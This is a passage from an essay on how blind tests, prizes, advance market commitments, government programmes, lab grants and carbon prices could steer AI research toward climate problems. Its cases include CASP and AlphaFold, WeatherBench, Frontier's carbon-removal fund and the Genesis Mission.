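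Every two years, CASP's organisers collect proteins whose shapes no laboratory has published yet. Competitors receive only the sequences and send in their predictions. Assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results, without knowing which team made each prediction. Since 1998 they have scored each prediction by averaging the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. If the percentages are 60, 80, 96 and 100, the score is 84. A random guess scores about 20, and a prediction that scores above 95 is as good as a laboratory measurement.

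The early results were poor. In 1997 the New York Times summed them up as "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and between about 2002 and 2016 progress almost stopped. Moult thinks the failures were useful because they showed which fashionable methods did not work. In *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, he told Chen that scientists would have stuck with some of those methods for years without the contest.

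The method that eventually worked relies on evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species gives clues to its shape. Better statistics made these clues usable from about 2010, and deep learning made them much more precise. DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold and won, although it had the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4.

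The assessors, who knew the winner only as group 427, wondered whether it had cheated. Lupas's laboratory had failed for almost ten years to interpret its X-ray data on one protein, so nobody could have copied the answer. With group 427's prediction, the laboratory solved the structure easily.

DeepMind later published free predictions for some 200 million proteins, and scientists have used them in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. DeepMind succeeded partly because the public had already spent billions of dollars on the data. CASP also gave it a reason to choose this problem, because biologists had in effect used the contest to turn an applied problem into a demonstration problem. The contest pays no prize money, but DeepMind saw a problem "where they could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way", as Moult put it in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold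 team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

A lab that takes on a problem to demonstrate its AI may leave once the demonstration succeeds. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, whose work had brought Google prestige but little direct revenue. Some staff had moved to Gemini projects, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*. Much of the useful work is still to be done. CASP reports that progress seems to have levelled off since 2024, and that current methods often fail to predict how antibodies attach to their targets, which matters for designing drugs. Other researchers can continue because DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and gave academics access to the trained model.

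### Tests for climate problems

Weather forecasting developed in a similar way. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used to train ECMWF's AI system, was already public when Stephan Rasp and colleagues released WeatherBench in 2020. WeatherBench offered a simplified version of the data and a standard way to score forecasts three and five days ahead. At the time, neural networks were much less accurate than conventional forecasts. By the end of 2023, models from Huawei and Google DeepMind had beaten ECMWF's physics-based model on most of the usual measures. WeatherBench contributed less to this progress than the data did, but it let newcomers compare their methods without first training in meteorology.

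WeatherBench's main score also had a flaw. It penalised each forecast by the square of its error, which favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 metres per second at either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecaster who names one town is right half the time. The other half, the forecast is off by 20 at both towns, for a penalty of 20² + 20² = 800, so the average penalty is 400. A forecaster who predicts an increase of 10 at both towns always gets a penalty of 10² + 10² = 200. The vague forecast gets the lower penalty, although it describes a storm that can't happen and would leave both towns underprepared. A later version, WeatherBench 2, added scores for forecasts that give probabilities and a check for lost detail.

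Facebook's AI laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University launched the Open Catalyst Project in 2020 to prepare a chemistry problem for AI researchers to work on. The aim was to find cheaper catalysts, materials that speed up reactions such as making hydrogen with renewable electricity. The project published more than a million simulations of molecules settling on surfaces and invited others to train models that could predict the results much faster. As with GNoME's crystals, a good result in simulation doesn't mean anyone can make the catalyst or that it will last.

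In 2024 the project's researchers began to address this by making 572 samples and testing hundreds of electrodes in working cells. They combined these measurements with their calculations and identified platinum as a top catalyst for hydrogen, although their experiments had included no platinum. Chemists already knew that platinum works very well, so the method passed a fair check, but they want to replace platinum because it is expensive.

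Materials that capture carbon dioxide would suit a contest closer to CASP. Laboratories could make new materials, measure how much carbon dioxide each absorbs from damp air, and keep the results secret until competitors had submitted predictions. If making and testing a material costs $5,000, as in the earlier example, 300 materials would cost $1.5 million, a tenth of the estimated cost of OpenAI's effort on the Millennium problems. The thousands of measurements that competitors need for training would cost more.

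The organisers would also have to keep competitors from adjusting their models to the test. The Virtual Cell Challenge, which copies CASP, asks models to predict how a cell reacts when researchers silence a gene. According to Chen, it gave competitors data on 150 genes for training, used 50 for a public leaderboard and withheld 100 for the final ranking. Tuning a model to climb the leaderboard therefore doesn't improve its results on the hidden genes.

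Climate projections can't have a proper blind test because the outcomes won't be known for decades. Ai2 plans to test NeuralGCM+ on the past 50 years, but climate modellers already know what happened in those years, and CASP's founders wanted to remove that weakness. One group could partly fix this by simulating a much warmer world with a detailed physical model and withholding the results while other groups try to predict them. A contest would be pointless for a carbon price, because better predictions of how voters behave would not make them agree.

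### Prizes

A prize lets a sponsor attract many teams and pay only those that succeed. The largest climate prize was XPRIZE Carbon Removal, which Elon Musk's foundation funded with $100 million in 2021. More than 1,300 teams took part, and finalists had to remove at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year. In April 2025 the $50 million grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on small farms, mainly in India. The rock slowly reacts with carbon dioxide and water and improves the soil.

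The requirement to remove real carbon made this a better test than a computer benchmark. However, a prize pays only once, and a company that can remove 1,000 tonnes still needs customers for the next million. Prize money also matters little to the biggest AI labs, and OpenAI isn't claiming the Millennium Prize. Fame would probably attract such labs more than money, so a well-known climate prize with a modest award would suit them better than an obscure one with a large award.

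### Promising to buy

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. It is meant to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. A company has to pay for research and a factory before it sells anything. Once it has spent the money, buyers can insist on a lower price, because the company would rather sell cheaply than leave the factory idle. If the company expects this, it may never build the factory.

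The best-known commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how it worked. Companies promised to supply a number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year earned the same fraction of the fund:

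30/200 × $1.5 billion = $225 million

The fund paid this as a bonus on the company's first sales. GSK and Pfizer each made a promise of this size in 2010.

Suppose the factory costs $400 million and each dose costs $2 to make (both figures are invented). The company sells 300 million doses over the ten years. The table shows its profit, in millions of dollars, at the maximum price and at $2.90, the price buyers had negotiated by 2020.

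| | Price of $3.50 | Price of $2.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fund | 450 − 400 = 50 | 270 − 400 = −130 |
| With the fund | 450 + 225 − 400 = 275 | 270 + 225 − 400 = 95 |

Without the fund, the company loses money if buyers force the price down. With it, the factory pays for itself either way.

Payments from the fund had to depend on how much a company could supply each year. If the fund had only paid a bonus on each dose, a single supplier with a small factory could have slowly collected the whole $1.5 billion and would have had little reason to build a bigger one.

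Kremer and colleagues report that by 2020 the vaccine had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They helped design the programme, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which poor countries received over roughly the same period without an advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. By July 2026, 71% of the world's children were protected against pneumococcal disease, according to Stop Pneumonia's *Historic Milestone* (2026).

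The commitment did much less for invention. An independent evaluation for Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the programme, found that it had very little influence on research and development, because two suitable vaccines were already in advanced trials when donors chose the target. Kremer and colleagues point out that such targets are politically attractive, because a company with a nearly finished product has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment and politicians prefer results while they are still in office. The programme is therefore only weak evidence that guaranteed demand produces inventions, though it is good evidence that such demand gets factories built.

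### Frontier's carbon-removal fund

Frontier has used the same idea for carbon removal since 2022. It pools money from companies including Google and Anthropic, pays some early-stage suppliers in advance, and contracts to pay larger ones only on delivery. In June 2026 its members added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

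Frontier's *Progress* shows that by October, its buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons, and suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5% of what they had sold. The average contract price was about $370 a ton. The world emits 40 billion tonnes a year, so it takes about 72 seconds to emit as much as suppliers had delivered.

Many of the contracts have years to run, so the low share delivered is not by itself a sign of failure. In a deal announced that month, Frontier's buyers agreed to pay $11.7 million for 20,932 tons due between 2028 and 2031, or $559 a ton. Deliveries are also growing quickly, and more than two thirds of the total has arrived since November 2025. But Frontier warns that some tons may never arrive, and it aims for a price below $100 a ton.

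Frontier says that in 2022 about a dozen companies were trying to remove carbon and that there are now hundreds. Other buyers, tax credits and the XPRIZE also encouraged them, so it's hard to tell how many would exist without Frontier. The fund has at least helped identify which methods look promising. Frontier now expects that capturing carbon dioxide from the air with machines will cost $200 to $300 a ton even at large scale, and removing a billion tons a year this way would take about 6% of the world's electricity. A better capture material could change this estimate, so finding one would be a useful target for an AI lab.

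A commitment could also change which problem a lab chooses. In the earlier example of two labs racing for publicity, a promise to buy slightly more than $20 million of extra capture material would have led one lab to give up the conjecture. The sponsor would have paid nothing if that lab had failed.

### Government research programmes

The largest public effort to direct AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 problems for the mission. About a quarter of them concern nuclear weapons and security, and none mentions the climate in its title.

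Several of the challenges could still help to cut emissions. One aims to deliver nuclear plants at least twice as fast by using AI in design, licensing and construction. Another aims to make decisions about the electricity grid, including those on connecting new plants, 20 to 100 times faster. Both deal with delays in building, which most AI research on climate doesn't cover. A challenge on predicting water supplies includes the physics of clouds, which could also improve climate projections. But the challenge on underground energy could raise emissions, because it covers oil and gas as well as geothermal heat, and one of its goals is to "increase hydrocarbon resource recovery".

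IFP supports the Genesis Mission but thinks 26 challenges are too many, and points out that the Manhattan Project had one. It wants the department to choose fewer goals and set numerical targets for them, as it did for nuclear plants. At the time of IFP's review, the department had awarded $320 million for a shared computing and data platform and was about to choose recipients for another $294 million to work on the challenges. That is a small sum compared with the AI labs' spending, so the programme's main attraction for them is probably access to the national laboratories' data and equipment. It is too early to judge the programme's results.

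The European Union's own programme, Destination Earth, focuses on the climate and began operating in June 2024. ECMWF and two European space organisations are building two detailed simulations of the planet, increasingly using AI. One covers extreme weather a few days ahead. The other covers the climate decades ahead, at a scale of a few kilometres, so governments can plan flood defences or decide where to put wind farms.

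A government's choice of projects matters more than whether it calls them climate projects. Destination Earth is mostly about adaptation. It can help a city prepare for heavier rain, but it doesn't make clean energy cheaper. The Genesis Mission doesn't mention climate, but it may do more for mitigation if its work on reactors and the grid succeeds.

### Grants and free access from AI labs

On 10 September 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Navier-Stokes proof, the OpenAI Foundation announced $60 million for weather and crop-disease forecasts. The money goes to six organisations, including the University of Chicago and Precision Development, both of which worked on India's monsoon forecasts. The organisations aim to help governments reach 100 million small farmers in Asia and East Africa within three years. The grant comes to 60 cents per farmer and is about four times the estimated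 cost of OpenAI's effort on the Millennium problems.

The plan is sensible because it funds every step from producing forecasts to getting them to farmers. Some grantees will work with national forecasters to adapt AI weather models, while others will turn the forecasts into advice and send it to farmers by phone. Digital Green, for example, will add the forecasts to a farming app with more than two million users.

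The project is too new to have results of its own, so the foundation relies on earlier randomised trials in which farmers who received forecasts changed what they planted and, in some cases, earned more. Its headline target of 100 million farmers counts everyone it reaches, whether they use the forecast to save a crop or delete the message. The foundation should therefore also measure harvests or incomes in a sample of villages, with a comparison group.

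Anthropic supports science mainly by giving researchers free use of its models. Its AI for Science programme, which focuses particularly on biology and the life sciences, offers successful applicants up to $20,000 in credits over six months. Under the official rules, Anthropic chooses the winners "in its sole discretion". One recipient, the Australian National University, plans to use the credits for research, teaching and better diagnosis of disease (ANU, 2026). The credits' effect on science is still unclear.

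Credits cost an AI lab little and bring it publicity and future customers, so it has a reason to keep offering them. They can't pay for a laboratory technician or a field trial, but they can be worth a lot to a project that mostly needs computing, such as translating an old climate model into modern code. However, a lab can end a free programme whenever it likes, and a university that has built its research around one company's model may then have to start paying or begin again.

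### Making clean technology pay

A carbon price influences every company that burns fuel and everyone who might sell it a better alternative, while grants and contests influence a few hundred teams. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous explain how policies like a carbon price affect what people invent.

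Suppose a research team can cut costs by 1% in either fossil energy, with sales of $900 billion a year, or clean energy, with sales of $100 billion. The team will probably choose fossil energy, because its invention would save $9 billion there and only $1 billion in clean energy. Fossil energy then becomes cheaper and keeps its larger market, which attracts the next team too. Each team can also build on earlier discoveries, so past research gives fossil energy a further advantage.

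Acemoglu and colleagues show that a government can break this pattern with a carbon tax and subsidies for clean research. The tax makes the clean market larger, and the subsidies make up for clean technology's smaller stock of knowledge. The subsidies can be temporary if clean energy is a close enough substitute for fossil energy, because companies will improve clean technology for profit once it has caught up. Using both policies costs less than relying on a very high tax alone. Waiting makes the change more expensive because fossil technology keeps improving.

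There is good evidence that prices influence what companies invent. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al., 2016) studied car-industry patents in 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less petrol and diesel engine technology. Companies also tended to keep patenting whichever kind they had patented before, as the theory predicts.

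Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found a smaller effect in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), a study of Europe's carbon market. The market increased low-carbon patents by up to 10% among the companies it regulated, but by only about 1% across Europe, because those companies held a small share of the patents. Carbon prices were also low for much of the period.

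Cheap fossil fuel can push inventors away from clean energy. In a 2023 working paper, Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous examined the American shale gas boom. Gas replaced coal, which reduced emissions at first, but it also discouraged research on clean energy, and in their model this eventually leads to higher emissions. AI that makes oil and gas cheaper to extract could have the same effect. A lab that sells its models to everyone will have many customers in whichever industry has the bigger market, regardless of what its own scientists want to work on.

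The main weakness of a carbon price is political. Australia, for example, repealed its carbon price. An inventor who expects the next government to abolish the price will ignore it, so a modest price that companies trust may encourage more research than a high one they expect to disappear. Governments can also create demand by buying clean products or requiring others to use them. Such rules usually cost more per tonne of emissions avoided than a carbon price, but voters often mind them less because the cost is harder to see.

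### Rewarding applied research

Universities could encourage applied work by changing whom they hire and promote. They would have to give a researcher credit for a forecasting system that a power company uses every day, even if the system contains no new method. Some big AI conferences have opened sections for papers on social problems, which makes such work easier to publish but doesn't ensure that anyone uses it afterward.

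Researchers interviewed by Majumdar and colleagues described projects that worked and then stopped because nobody was paid to maintain them. One team gave conservation groups money to hire people for the upkeep, but the groups still couldn't manage it. According to figures cited in the study, 55% of such projects receive less than $250,000. To keep its inventions in use, a university would need permanent engineers, whose salaries a three-year research grant rarely covers.

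Rewarding researchers for getting their systems used may lead them to push those systems on people who have better uses for their time. When one team offered AI to wildlife rangers, a senior official was enthusiastic, but the rangers said, "we just need better shoes." Universities should therefore ask users whether a system helped them, preferably a year after the researchers have left.

Scientists also need credit for reporting failures. Chen describes a grant programme for research on ageing that arranged for a journal to publish its negative results. The same arrangement would help with materials for batteries and carbon capture, where chemists mostly publish recipes that worked. An AI model trained only on successful recipes has little chance of predicting which ones will fail.

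### If the delay lies in building

The table compares these approaches by whom they influence and whether they would still help if the technology existed but people were slow to build it. The verdicts are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Approach | Whom it mainly influences | Does it help with delays in building? |
|---|---|---|
| Public data and blind tests | AI labs and academics | No |
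| Prizes | Start-ups, and labs if the prize is famous | Slightly, if winners must run a working plant |
| Advance market commitments | Any company that could supply the product | Yes, if the delay comes from a lack of buyers |
| Government research programmes | National laboratories and their partners, including AI labs | Sometimes, as with licensing and grid connections |
| Grants from labs | Charities, universities and governments | Yes, if they pay for delivery |
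| Free credits from labs | Researchers | No |
| Carbon prices and rules that create demand | Everyone | Yes, if the delay comes from cost |
| Career rewards | Academics | Slightly, by keeping finished systems in use |

A famous blind test is probably the best-value way to get AI labs in particular to change course. It costs little and appeals to the same wish for a clear public success that led the labs to mathematics. It would work best for problems that need an invention, such as a carbon-capture material or a cheap catalyst.

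The approaches that help with building mostly bypass the labs, because they pay whoever supplies the product, with or without AI. None of them can make a town accept a power line. They also need far more money. Even if Frontier reached its target of $100 a ton, its entire $1.8 billion would remove only 18 million tons of carbon dioxide, which the world emits in about four hours. Frontier expects that removing carbon on a useful scale will take hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2050, mostly through government policy. It now signs contracts only where it can see how such demand might arise.
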